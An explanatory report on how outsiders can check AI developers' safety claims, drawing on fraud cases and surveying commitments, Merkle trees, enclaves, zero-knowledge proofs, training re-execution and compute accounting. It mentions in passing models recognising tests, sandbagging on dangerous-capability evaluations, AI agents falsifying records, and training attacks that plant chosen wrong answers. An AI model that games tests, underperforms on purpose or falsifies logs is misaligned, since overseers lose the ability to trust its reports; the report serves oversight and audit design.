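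Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014, Automotive Fleet reports. It offered technical explanations and a recall that did not solve the problem. It admitted what it had done in September 2015, after the two regulators demanded an explanation and refused to approve its next diesels without one, according to CARB's *EPA, California Notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act Violations*. The cars had been on sale for about seven years by then. Volkswagen pleaded guilty to three crimes, including obstructing justice by destroying documents, and agreed to a $2.8 billion criminal penalty, according to the Department of Justice.

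The regulators had good evidence for well over a year before they got an honest answer, and they got it by threatening to keep new cars off the market. No American regulator can yet keep a frontier developer's products off the market, though the bills in Congress would allow it.

### Wirecard

Wirecard, a German payments company, reported holding €1.9 billion in trust accounts in Asia. The accounting firm EY had approved its financial statements for about a decade. Brundage and colleagues cite Wirecard and Enron as examples of what happens when auditors depend on a few large clients. That explanation fits Enron better, since EY was far too big to need Wirecard's fees. EY's more obvious failure was in how it checked the cash.

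An auditor normally confirms a bank balance by asking the bank. According to the Financial Times, Wirecard's auditor, EY, didn't do this for about three years for up to €1 billion of the company's cash supposedly held in Singapore, and instead relied on documents and screenshots from Wirecard and a trustee. EY has said that an elaborate fraud involving several parties deceived it. In 2023 Germany's audit regulator fined the firm €500,000 and barred it from taking on new listed clients for two years.

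The Financial Times began questioning Wirecard's accounts in 2015. In January 2019, with help from a whistleblower in Wirecard's Singapore office, it reported suspected forgery there. Germany's financial regulator responded by banning new bets against Wirecard's shares for two months and filing a criminal complaint against two of the newspaper's journalists. Prosecutors later dropped the complaint. Wirecard denied the reports and hired another accounting firm, KPMG, to answer them. In April 2020 KPMG said it could not verify much of the business Wirecard had reported.

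By then the money was supposedly at two banks in the Philippines. In June 2020 both banks said the documents were forged and that Wirecard was not a client. The company filed for insolvency about a week later, five years after the first critical articles. Markus Braun, its former chief executive, went on trial in Munich in 2022. He has denied wrongdoing and says others deceived him.

### Theranos

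Theranos, a Californian start-up, claimed that its machine could accurately run a wide range of laboratory tests on a few drops of blood from a finger. It began testing customers at Walgreens pharmacies in 2013. Its directors included George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state, and William Perry, a former defence secretary. Hardly any of the directors knew how to judge a medical laboratory, but their names reassured investors.

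An official inspection in 2013 also failed to expose the problem. John Carreyrou of the Wall Street Journal later wrote that the inspector saw the part of the laboratory with commercial machines but not the room with Theranos's own devices.

Tyler Shultz, George Shultz's grandson, worked at Theranos and saw its machines fail quality checks. In 2014 he complained to Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive, and then anonymously to a regulator in New York. He also told his grandfather, who believed Holmes at the time. Another employee, Erika Cheung, wrote to the federal laboratory regulator in September 2015. Both spoke to Carreyrou, who reported that October that Theranos ran most of its tests on other manufacturers' machines. Federal inspectors found problems serious enough to put patients in immediate jeopardy, and the company later voided two years of results from its own device.

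Theranos customers had been getting unreliable blood test results for about two years before the public found out. In 2022 a jury convicted the company's founder, Elizabeth Holmes, of defrauding investors and acquitted her on the charges concerning patients. She has maintained her innocence.

### Evidence the executives did not control

Executives at these companies controlled much of what official checkers saw. Volkswagen knew the test in advance, Wirecard supplied the paperwork for its own bank balance, and Theranos could choose which room an inspector saw. Volkswagen was caught through tests of cars in use, Wirecard through banks' own records, and Theranos through employees who had seen its machines fail. In the Gujarat pollution trial, a second team repeated readings as a similar check.

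The closest AI equivalent of a road test is to test the deployed model through an ordinary customer account. The developer must not be able to tell which accounts belong to testers, or it could give them a safer model. Even an honest developer can make the test unreliable. Brundage and colleagues note that companies sometimes switch to weaker versions under heavy load without telling evaluators. They also want legal protection for researchers who test in good faith. Researchers who repeatedly ask a chatbot about nerve agents may lose their accounts, whereas the West Virginia team could drive wherever it liked.

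AI oversight faces two problems that had no real parallel at Volkswagen. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the software that recognised a test, whereas an AI model can learn to recognise one without anybody at the company intending it. Outsiders could also test Volkswagen's cars on public roads, but they can't test a model that a developer uses only internally without the developer's cooperation.

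Cloud companies and chip suppliers hold the records that most resemble a bank's. They know roughly how much computing power they have supplied, so they are a good source for compute accounting. Wirecard's auditor trusted the wrong intermediary, so an AI auditor should get these figures directly from the supplier. This works less well when the supplier has an interest in what the figures show. Google runs its own data centres, and Microsoft and Amazon have invested in developers that buy computing power from them.

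In AI oversight, staff interviews can play the role that employees' accounts played in these cases. A regulator who had spoken privately to a few of Volkswagen's engineers in late 2006 might have stopped the scheme before any of the cars reached American customers. The people worth interviewing are those who run the tests, including some who have left, because their managers may know only the summary. They also need protection. Brundage and colleagues cite a survey of Boeing employees who certified aircraft on the US regulator's behalf, in which 39 per cent perceived "undue pressure" from management and 29 per cent feared consequences for raising safety concerns.

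### Where the comparison breaks down

Once somebody had the right evidence in these cases, there was little left to dispute. Cash can be counted, nitrogen oxide emissions can be measured against a legal limit in grams per mile, and a doctor who distrusts a blood test can send a second sample to another laboratory.

AI safety claims leave much more room for argument than Volkswagen's emissions claims, which were contradicted by a reading many times over the limit. Brundage and colleagues point out that organisations disagree about what counts as a dangerous capability and often don't state the criteria for passing a test. If a developer says that the risk from its model is "very low" and an outside tester finds something alarming, the developer can reply that the finding doesn't change its overall judgement, and it may be right.

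Some claims about AI, such as whether a filter was running on every platform, how much computing power a training run used, or what a model scored on a named test, are as checkable as a bank balance. Regulators and auditors should make developers state more of their safety case as claims of this kind. A developer could still be wrong about the overall risk, but it would find it harder to lie about the underlying facts.

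Private AI companies also lack some of the people who catch fraud elsewhere. Short-sellers and financial analysts together exposed 28 per cent of the frauds in the first study, but they have little reason to look at a company without listed shares. If Anthropic or OpenAI listed its shares, it would attract both groups.

Some AI failures also can't be undone after they are discovered. A developer can't recall a model's weights once someone has stolen them, whereas Volkswagen could recall its cars and Theranos could withdraw its test results, though late.

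## What can cryptography prove about a model and its tests?

In April 2025, Meta released its Llama 4 models and entered one of them, Maverick, on LMArena, a leaderboard where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The entry came second, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts* pointed out that this entry was a variant optimised for conversation, not the version anyone could download.

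Meta had accurately called the entry "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", and LMArena did not specifically forbid customised models, according to heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark*. LMArena said Meta "should have made it clearer" that the model was customised (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, and The Decoder (2025) noted that the entry gave longer answers with more formatting and frequent emoticons. LMArena ranked the ordinary Maverick below several older rivals, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AINews reports. A social media post in TechEdt's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

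A Meta spokesperson told TechCrunch that the company tries "all types of custom variants" and that this one was "a chat optimized version we experimented with", according to *Meta's Maverick AI Model Performance*, a repost on All Global News. Neowin's *Llama 4 maverick* reports that a Meta executive denied that the company had manipulated its benchmark scores.

LMArena could settle the matter because Meta had published the ordinary model's weights. Outsiders can't do that with a closed model. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* that an outside evaluator can't confirm that the model it tested is the one the company serves.

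### Fixing a record in advance

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short code. SHA-256, a common one, produces 32 bytes whether the file is a one-page test plan or the weights of a model with 400 billion parameters. The same file always gives the same code, but changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same code, or to work back from the code to an unknown file. A developer can therefore publish the code to commit to the file's exact content without revealing it. This is called a cryptographic commitment.

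Short or predictable files need an extra step. Suppose a developer commits to a test score between 0.0 and 100.0 per cent. There are only 1,001 possible scores, so a rival could hash them all in well under a second and see which one matches. To prevent this, the developer hashes the message *m* together with a long random number *r* and publishes the result, *c* = H(*r*, *m*), where H is the hash function. It keeps *r* secret until it reveals the message.

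A developer that plans to release a model in June could use commitments like this:

| Date | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| May 1 | Commits to its test plan, which covers the questions, the number of attempts, the grading rules and a danger threshold of 20 per cent |
| May 8 | Commits to the model's weights, filters and standing instructions |
| May 20 | Finishes the tests with a score of 14 per cent, and commits to the score and all the transcripts |
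| June 10 | Releases the model |
| September | Gives an auditor the files and the random numbers |

The auditor recomputes the three codes and compares them with the published ones. If the threshold was 10 per cent in May and the developer raised it after seeing the score, the first code won't match. She can regrade the transcripts under the original rules. She can also hash the weights on the servers that customers use, if she has access to them. The dates need independent confirmation too, because a developer could backdate a code on its own website. Sending each code to a regulator or a public log on the day it is created would be enough.

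A commitment proves that a record has not changed since the developer committed to it, but not that the record was true or complete. A developer could invent transcripts and commit to them the next day. It could also commit to several results and reveal only the lowest. An auditor can prevent this selective reporting by numbering the commitments and insisting on seeing every file behind them, but she still won't find a test that the developer never committed to.

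A mismatch between hashes doesn't prove deceit, because saving the same weights in another format changes the hash, and developers often adjust their filters for good reasons. But if LMArena had published a hash of the weights of Meta's Llama 4 entry, anyone who downloaded Maverick could have seen on the first day that the two files were different, and asked why.

### Checking one record among a million

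If a developer committed to a log by hashing it all at once, an auditor would need the whole log, including many customers' private conversations, to check a single record. A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one, and lets the auditor check a record without seeing the whole log.

Suppose the log has 1,048,576 records. The developer hashes each record to get a code, then joins the codes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 codes. A second round leaves 262,144, and after 20 rounds only one remains, called the root. The developer publishes this 32-byte root.

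To prove later that a particular record was in the log, the developer hands over the record and 20 other codes, one for each round, totaling 640 bytes. The auditor hashes the record, joins the result to the first code, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining code until she reaches the top. If the final hash matches the published root, nobody has altered the record. Doubling the size of the log adds only one more code. For the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched after it discovered its fourth break-in, a proof would need 29 codes, or 928 bytes.

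Once the root is fixed, the auditor can choose which records to inspect. OpenAI selected the transcripts that METR's investigators read after the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI had published a root beforehand, the investigators could have drawn record numbers at random, and OpenAI would have had to produce those records or admit that it couldn't. If 1 per cent of the records show misbehaviour, a random sample of 300 will include at least one of them about 95 per cent of the time.

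But the tree contains only what the company logged. It also preserves false records just as well as true ones, including any that AI agents have falsified, as OpenAI's agents did. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar limit for web data, where a program can prove that a weather report came from a particular site, but not that the report is accurate.

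### Running the test inside a sealed chip

The auditor in the June example still needed somebody to let her onto the production servers. A trusted execution environment, or enclave, is another way to learn what a server is running. It is a sealed-off part of a processor that encrypts its own memory so the machine's operator can't read or change what happens inside. The chip contains a secret key that nobody should be able to extract. It uses this key to sign a hash of the software it has loaded, producing a statement called a hardware attestation. Anyone can check the signature with the chip maker's public key and compare the hash with the hash of software they have inspected.

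Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a prototype in which a developer and an auditor can run a safety test together without showing each other the model or the questions. It works in three steps:

1. **Preparation.** If the model is too big for the enclave, software inside an enclave compresses it. The chip signs a statement that links the hash of the full model to the hash of the compressed one.
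2. **Audit.** The developer sends in the encrypted weights, and the auditor sends in the encrypted test code and questions. The enclave runs the test and releases a single overall result. The signed statement ties that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the questions, and goes into a public log.
3. **Use.** When the developer later loads the model for customers, the enclave checks its hash against the log and stops if they don't match. Each reply comes with a signed statement that links it to the prompt, the model and the audit result.

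The last step addresses the Llama 4 problem because a customer could check that the reply came from the model that received the score.

The prototype ran a 4-bit compressed version of Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on Amazon's enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues gave it 500 prompts from each of three standard benchmarks. It scored 51.4 per cent on a general knowledge exam, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. It produced 1.84 tokens per second instead of 202, and 100,000 tokens cost $5.80 instead of $0.12, about 48 times as much. Most of the extra cost came from running the model on ordinary processors, because these enclaves could not use graphics chips. The enclave itself roughly doubled the cost. Schnabl and colleagues thought graphics chips that support enclaves could reduce the total overhead to about five times.

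The signed link proves that the compressed model came from the full model, but not that they behave alike, and here their scores differed by more than seven points. In a test for dangerous abilities, a similar difference could make the full model look safer than it is. An enclave big enough for the full model would remove this problem.

An attestation moves trust from the developer to the chip maker and to whoever holds the machine. In the prototype, Amazon was both. Physical attacks on chips of this kind have succeeded, and NVIDIA says its H100 protection does not cover "sophisticated physical attacks", according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. A developer that owns its data centre could attack the chips for months unobserved, so a sceptical auditor would want the machine in someone else's building, or at least sealed.

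Schnabl and colleagues suggest running each step on more than one kind of enclave, using chips from different makers, so that people can choose which attestation to believe. A forger would then have to defeat every kind that a careful reader relies on. But every enclave would contain the model and the questions, so a single broken chip could leak both.

### Signed claims about training

Developers can also sign statements about how they made a model. In *Attesting LLM Pipelines*, Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos (2026) propose signed records of the data, code, settings and hardware behind a training run, each tied to the hash of the resulting model. An organisation would check these records before letting the model into its systems, and quarantine it if there was too little evidence. This is a position paper with planned experiments but no results yet. Tan and colleagues accept that such checks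 can't rule out a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a rare trigger sets off.

A signature shows who made a statement and that nobody has changed it since. If the developer signs, a reader still has only the developer's word, though a dated and signed falsehood would be hard to defend in court. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that runs the training, hashes the datasets, the model and the logs, and signs the record in place of the developer. In the paper's tests, the platform reliably detected unauthorised changes to the files and barely slowed the training.

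Vandendriessche and colleagues make this secure by stopping users from running their own code. Their prototype handles only fairly simple classification and prediction tasks, with workflows approved in advance. A frontier developer writes its own training code and often owns the computers too, so there is no neutral platform to do the signing. The researchers mention that a government consumer protection agency could back such a platform, which might work for smaller companies that rent their computing power.

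### Proving the calculation itself

A zero-knowledge proof doesn't depend on a trusted chip or platform. For a language model, it would show roughly that *y* = F(*W*, *x*), meaning that the model's program F, run with the weights *W* on the prompt *x*, gives the reply *y*. It also shows that *W* matches a commitment the developer has already published. The person checking sees the prompt, the reply, the commitment and the proof, but not the weights.

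A proof that a computation was done correctly is only useful if checking it is much easier than redoing the work. Most of a model's arithmetic is multiplying large tables of numbers, called matrices, and the result of such a multiplication can be checked quickly. Suppose a developer claims that the product of two matrices A and B, each with 8,192 rows and columns, is C. Recomputing the product takes about 550 billion multiplications of individual numbers. But a checker can pick a random column of numbers *r* and test whether A(B*r*) = C*r*, which takes about 200 million. If the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a prime near two billion, a wrong C passes this test at most about once in two billion tries. Proof systems for AI combine random checks related to this one with commitments, so that the checker doesn't need A or B.

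The method needs exact whole-number arithmetic, and developers don't normally run models that way. Ordinary AI chips round their results, and the rounding can vary with the chip and with how many requests it handles at once. Researchers therefore build a whole-number copy of the model and prove statements about the copy.

In November 2026, Anthropic and academic collaborators announced FlashProve, which they had built and tested on Llama 4 Maverick, in Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026). Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, describes a rival system from the same month that needs only one graphics chip and about six cents' worth of computing for a request of 4,096 tokens. The table compares both with an older system, zkLLM, using measurements from *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) and figures for FlashProve from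 Pogorelec and from Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*.

| | zkLLM | FlashProve | Sable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion, of which each token uses about 17 billion | Qwen2.5, 32 billion |
| Time to prove | 388 seconds for one run | About 225 seconds for 24 requests of 1,024 tokens | 92.5 seconds for one request of 4,096 tokens |
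| Size of proof | 0.18 MB | 18.8 MB per request | About 141 MB |
| Time to check | 2.4 seconds | 17 to 21 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Hides the weights | Yes | Yes | No |

Sable's lack of secrecy matters for a closed model, because about 20,000 proofs would reveal its weights. FlashProve keeps them secret but proves less about each reply. According to Solberg, a FlashProve proof by default covers only the model's top choice for the next token. An optional setting covers every token of a reply but applies a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices that a model normally makes between likely words, and it still passes a reply that somebody has cut short. Sable checks both the random choices and whether the reply is complete. Solberg has a competing system to promote, but anyone can test these claims because they are specific and the code is public.

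Anthropic's team also proved in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, that FlashProve's protocol accepts only true statements of the kind it covers. The team warns that the software might not match the protocol exactly, so it released a second, slower checker written in Lean. The two checkers agreed on every test proof.

FlashProve takes about 72 times as much chip time as an ordinary reply, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. That is far too much for every customer request but practical for a safety test. A test with 1,000 questions, at 1,024 tokens per question and answer, would take one chip about two and a half hours. Many standard tests are multiple choice, so the auditor may need a proof of only a single token. After release, the developer could prove a random sample of one in 10,000 replies for less than 1 per cent extra computing, as long as it commits to all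 the replies before it learns which ones it must prove.

Proof systems can't yet handle longer tests, including tests of what agents do on their own, which matter most for loss of control. FlashProve stops at 1,024 tokens per request and Sable's longest proof covers 16,384, while some of the OpenAI agents' transcripts ran to millions.

Another weakness is that the whole-number copy does not always match the original model. On two sets of text, FlashProve's copy picked a different next token in 6.8 and 9.4 per cent of positions. For Sable the figure was 13.7 per cent. A developer must therefore either serve the copy to its customers or prove something about a model that is only similar to the one it sells. Serving the copy seems feasible, since Solberg's version ran about as fast as a common compressed version for a single user. With 32 users at once, however, it ran at 79 per cent of the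 compressed version's speed, and it also lost some accuracy.

In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) tries to avoid the copy. The developer serves its normal model, records the calculation, and then proves that randomly chosen parts of the calculation are correct to within the expected rounding. This fits commercial practice better but gives a weaker guarantee. At the default settings, a company could skip just under half of the computing for every reply and still pass. Song argues that real cheats are cruder, such as sending a whole request to a cheaper model, and that a sample would catch those. Song's main timing test took 450 seconds on a much smaller model, with 0.6 billion parameters. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) also saves work by proving a sample of a model's layers, and reached a 70-billion-parameter model in a single run.

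These proofs don't depend on the developer's honesty about the calculation, but they do depend on the checking software and on standard assumptions about hash functions. The auditor also has to know that the commitment in the proof is the one for the model she tested. A proof covers only what is inside F. Anthropic's bioweapons filters are separate programs, so a valid proof of the model's replies would not have revealed that the filters were off on the contractor platforms. A proof also cannot establish whether the questions were hard enough or whether the model was underperforming on purpose.

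### Proofs of training

A proof of training is meant to show that a developer produced a model's weights by running a stated procedure on data it had committed to. In principle, it could prove that the developer had filtered out certain material, such as papers on dangerous viruses, without revealing the rest of the data.

Proving how a model was trained is harder than proving how it answered a question, because training takes far more computing. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) measures how long a developer needs to answer one challenge of 512 tokens. The time rose from 15.7 seconds for a model with 0.125 billion parameters to 130.6 seconds for one with 13 billion. Committing to the weights added a little over two minutes per billion parameters.

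Frontier developers train on trillions of tokens. At the proving speed for the largest model, one prover would take about 80,000 years to prove every 512-token piece of a 10-trillion-token run. Any practical scheme would have to check a sample, and re-running short segments of the training may take less computation than proving them. Even a complete proof would cover only the run that the developer chose to prove, so finding undisclosed runs would require compute accounting.

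### What developers do with these tools

Frontier developers have tried several of these techniques, mostly as experiments. Google took part in the double-blind trial on a Gemini model. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, have also been involved in trials of protected evaluation. In June 2025, Anthropic and the security firm Pattern Labs published a design in which a server receives its secret keys only after proving that it started with the right software. They called it "just a sketch", according to noze.

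FlashProve is a research prototype, and the published tests used Meta's weights rather than Claude's. Anthropic writes that such proofs could help verify whether companies comply with rules on the pace of AI development. Razzaq's summary of the announcement adds that regulators could use them to make sure companies serve only approved models. That would be useful under the bills in Congress that require approval before release, since approval means little if the company can quietly swap the model afterwards.

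According to noze, the best evidence available to ordinary business customers today is the log. Amazon's Bedrock service, which sells access to many companies' models, does not log requests by default.

Unlike the methods that are still prototypes, commitments use decades-old technology and cost almost nothing. A developer could give a regulator the hash of its test plan before testing starts, then print the hashes of the plan, weights and transcripts in its next system card. An honest company would risk very little. The main drawback for the company would come later, when an auditor asked to see the files and it could no longer choose which version to show her.

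## Can outsiders check what a training run did?

Suppose a developer claims that it kept papers on dangerous viruses out of a model's training data. Training takes months and thousands of chips, and it produces a file of numbers. Nobody can check the claim by reading that file. A cryptographic proof of the whole run would take far too long, so researchers have mostly used a cruder method, repeating parts of the training and comparing the results.

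Repeating a declared run can show whether the developer carried it out as described. It can't show whether the developer also trained something it never declared, and finding that out takes records of chips, electricity and network traffic. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, build their survey of the field around this distinction. They wrote mainly about agreements between rival states, and they cover only work that occupies thousands of high-end chips for months. (Miles Brundage, whose institute promotes the AI Assurance Levels, is one of the co-authors.)

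### Re-running part of a declared run

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of data, works out how a small change in each weight would affect the model's errors (the gradient), and adjusts the weights accordingly. Anyone who starts from the same weights and uses the same batch and settings should get almost the same result. A check by re-execution works like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and records which data it used between them, in what order.
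2. It publishes a cryptographic commitment to these records, so that it can't change them unnoticed.
3. A random draw, made after the commitment, picks some of the segments between checkpoints.
4. The verifier loads the checkpoint at the start of each chosen segment, repeats the training steps, and compares the result with the checkpoint at the end.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) argues against repeating the whole training run because it would cost as much as the original and developers would probably refuse to reveal their data, weights and settings.

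The odds of detection are the same as for a random sample of transcripts. If 1 per cent of a run's 10,000 segments are false, a verifier who re-runs 300 at random has about a 95 per cent chance of catching at least one, and uses 3 per cent of the original computing. If only one segment is false, the chance drops to 3 per cent, and the verifier would have to re-run 9,500 segments to raise it to 95 per cent.

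Re-running a random sample of the training works well against a company that skips work to save money, because it must skip work often to save much, but it can easily miss a short burst of training with a large effect, such as teaching a model to underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. A developer would probably add such a burst near the end of training, so the verifier could also re-run the entire final stage. The verifier also has to confirm that the last checkpoint is the model customers use.

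### From proof-of-learning to OVIG

*Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) already described most of the method, including a hash tree and checks chosen by the verifier. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed it for two commercial uses: proving who had trained a stolen model, and checking the work of outside computers that had helped train a model. They argued that forging a record by working backwards from the finished weights would take at least as much computing as honest training. Other researchers later found forgeries that passed the original check.

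The argument from cost is also weaker when the developer is the suspect. A thief may not be able to afford another training run, but a frontier developer has plenty of computing power and may have trained the model in full, though not in the way it claims.

In 2023, Choi and colleagues proposed a scheme for checking what a training run did, called proof-of-training-data. As Baker and colleagues describe it, the verifier checks that the starting weights and the order of the data were random, which stops a developer from choosing either to fit a false record. Models tend to memorise recent examples, so the verifier also checks whether each checkpoint has memorised the data it should have been trained on most recently. These tests need little enough computation to run on every segment of the training run. That helps to catch a record pieced together from several runs, which would be false only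 at the joins, so checking a random sample of segments would probably miss it. But the tests rely on patterns observed in models, and experiments have covered only a limited set of forgeries.

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) designed the scheme in *OVIG* for companies that pay someone else to fine-tune a model. A committee re-runs randomly chosen segments of the training and compares gradients instead of weights, because a suspicious difference can shrink by the time it reaches the weights. The researchers ran the same training on ten kinds of graphics chip to measure how much honest results vary, and set the limit for suspicion at three times that variation.

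In the segments it opened, OVIG caught every shortcut the researchers tried, including dropping a tenth of the data from a batch and computing at lower precision than declared. The researchers also simulated a cheat who knew the rules and steered training towards chosen wrong answers. The cheat changed 86 of 100 targeted answers in a language model with 4 billion parameters when there was no check in place, and none when staying within OVIG's limits. A simpler test in the style of proof-of-learning, which measures the distance between two sets of weights, let the cheat change all 100 when segments were 2,000 steps long.

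In a related experiment on an image model, the cheat worked on all ten of its targets while overall accuracy fell by only 0.08 percentage points. An auditor who saw only the benchmark score would have had no reason to suspect cheating.

These results come from OVIG's developers, who tested the rival methods as limits on one kind of attack, not as complete systems. Their attacks on the language model involved training only about 25 million of its weights, while a frontier developer trains hundreds of billions.

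*SciCheck* (2026), a scheme for scientists who want to check each other's training runs, reduces the number of checkpoints they have to store. A checkpoint needs the weights and the extra numbers that let training resume, which together might take 12 bytes per parameter. For a model with 400 billion parameters, 10,000 checkpoints would fill about 48 petabytes. Under SciCheck, a scientist commits to the checkpoints after each pass through the data, a random draw picks the segments to check, and the scientist deletes the other checkpoints. A frontier developer could do the same every week, but a verifier who became suspicious a year later couldn't check a segment that the draw missed.

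| Scheme | What the verifier compares | What has to be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Proof-of-learning, 2021 | Re-run weights with recorded weights | The verifier is honest, a forger lacks the random details of the original run, and forging costs at least as much as training |
| Proof-of-training-data, 2023 | Also the randomness of the starting weights and data order, and the model's memory of recent data | The developer can fix the data order in advance, and the tests also catch forgeries that nobody has tried yet |
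| OVIG, 2026 | Gradients, against a limit set from honest runs | Most of the committee is honest, someone set the limit honestly, the evidence stays available, nobody can predict the draw, and fines deter the trainer |
| SciCheck, 2026 | How far the re-run ends from the recorded weights, relative to how far training moved them | Nobody can alter the public ledger or predict the draw, and the verifier has the declared data |

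OVIG does not fit frontier developers well. It assumes that a customer writes the training instructions and publishes them, along with the data and the starting model, before an untrusted company does the work. A frontier developer writes its own instructions and keeps nearly all of this material secret. Because the developer writes the instructions, the verifier also has to check that the training code does what it appears to do. Re-running deceptive code would give the same result without revealing the deception.

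### Why the same calculation gives different answers

The rounding that complicates cryptographic proofs also affects re-runs, because the result depends on the order in which numbers are added. If a machine that keeps three digits adds 0.4 to 100 twice, it rounds down to 100 each time. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. AI chips split each sum among thousands of small processors, which may finish in a different order each time, and different models of chip divide the work differently.

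Developers can remove the variation. Google trained its first Gemini models on fully deterministic equipment, according to Baker and colleagues. Developers can also record the rounding decisions so the verifier can follow them, but Su and colleagues calculate that one such system would need more than 1,000 times as much storage as theirs. A verifier can instead tolerate small differences, but this gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat and sometimes raises a false alarm. If an honest segment fails the check once in 1,000 times, a verifier who re-runs 300 segments has about a 26 per cent chance of seeing at least one failure from an honest developer. A failure should therefore lead to a second test, preferably on the same kind of chip as the original, before anyone imposes a penalty.

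Reinforcement learning is harder still to check. The model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Because the model creates much of its own training data during training, nobody can fix the order of that data beforehand, and the best defence in proof-of-training-data no longer works. A tiny rounding difference can also change one word of an attempt, and the rest may then be completely different.

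The verifier could accept the recorded attempts and re-run only the weight updates, but she would then have to check separately that the model produced those attempts. Baker and colleagues think a model's output can be repeated exactly if the developer records the random seeds, repeats whole batches of requests together, and uses whole-number arithmetic with consistent rounding. This would not cover agents that worked with live websites or other changing software unless the developer had also saved every response from that software. The gap is serious because reinforcement learning is where a developer might put pressure on the chain of thought, as METR found when it questioned Anthropic in 2025.

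### Accounting for every chip

Compute accounting looks for undeclared training by comparing all the work a developer's chips could have done with the work it has declared.

Take a developer with 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations per second. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume they achieve 40 per cent of that speed. Over a year of about 31.5 million seconds, they perform

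100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 31.5 million ≈ 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

If the developer can't explain 5 per cent of this, the gap is about 6 × 10^25 operations, or the work of 5,000 chips running all year. That is enough to train a model at six times the EU's threshold of 10^25, but not one that reaches California's 10^26. To rule out a hidden run of 10^25 operations at this developer, the accounts would have to balance to within 0.8 per cent, or within about 8 per cent for a run of 10^26. A gap doesn't prove that a hidden run took place, because the missing operations could have gone to thousands of small, forgotten experiments instead.

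The result depends heavily on the 40 per cent utilisation figure. If the chips reached 45 per cent, the declared work would have taken eight-ninths of the available time. In the remaining ninth, they could have performed another 1.6 × 10^26 operations, which is over California's threshold. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the work and the equipment.

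They suggest three ways to narrow this down. The verifier can assume that the developer ran its declared work about as efficiently as anyone could, and ask it to explain any extra chip time, but an honest company with inefficient software would then look as if it were hiding something. She can also estimate the number of operations from the chips' power use, though the relationship varies with the type of work and the temperature. Or she can compare the pattern of power use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce. Nobody has yet shown that any of these methods is precise enough to rely on.

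Compute accounting also depends on the declared work being real. A developer could hide other uses of its computing power by reporting training or customer requests that never happened, so the verifier needs to re-run a sample of those too. Compute accounting in turn makes re-execution harder to cheat, because a developer that has to explain all its computing power has little left for making a false training history. The developer would have to keep records of customer requests, and Baker and colleagues estimate that storing them would add around 0.01 per cent to the cost of answering. Privacy is the bigger difficulty, and they suggest keeping the records for only a short time or letting large customers store their own.

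### Records the developer doesn't control

The accounts are of little use if every number in them comes from the developer. Chip sales are the easiest place to start because few companies make the parts. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips, and three companies supply the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that researchers could trace many of the rest, but that would still leave roughly a million chips with no known owner, ten times as many as the developer in the example has.

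*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's total computation from the number of chips, their peak speed, their utilisation and the seconds they were active. The companies would report these totals twice a year, with supporting billing records, to the US agency that enforces export controls or to accredited auditors. Bills are good evidence because a customer would object to paying for chips it didn't use, and the cloud company wouldn't want to provide chips for free. A developer that rents from several cloud companies may look small to each of them, so the paper also proposes that the companies share information.

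Power meters give a check on both. A data centre with 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts, so an operator that declares that many but draws 15 megawatts would need to explain the difference. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation.

Network traffic contains more detail. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a system in which the verifier hashes and timestamps everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The developer must later show that its declared work matches this traffic. The method covers only data centres the verifier knows about. Taps between individual chips could reveal more, but each would fill a one-terabyte drive in 0.1 to 10 seconds, so they would have to record only samples.

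All these measurements require someone to visit the building. An inspector can count the chips, compare a random sample of their serial numbers with sales records, and look for hidden cables, unmetered generators or broken seals on the sensors. Nuclear inspectors have done similar work for decades, escorted by facility staff to protect the site's secrets.

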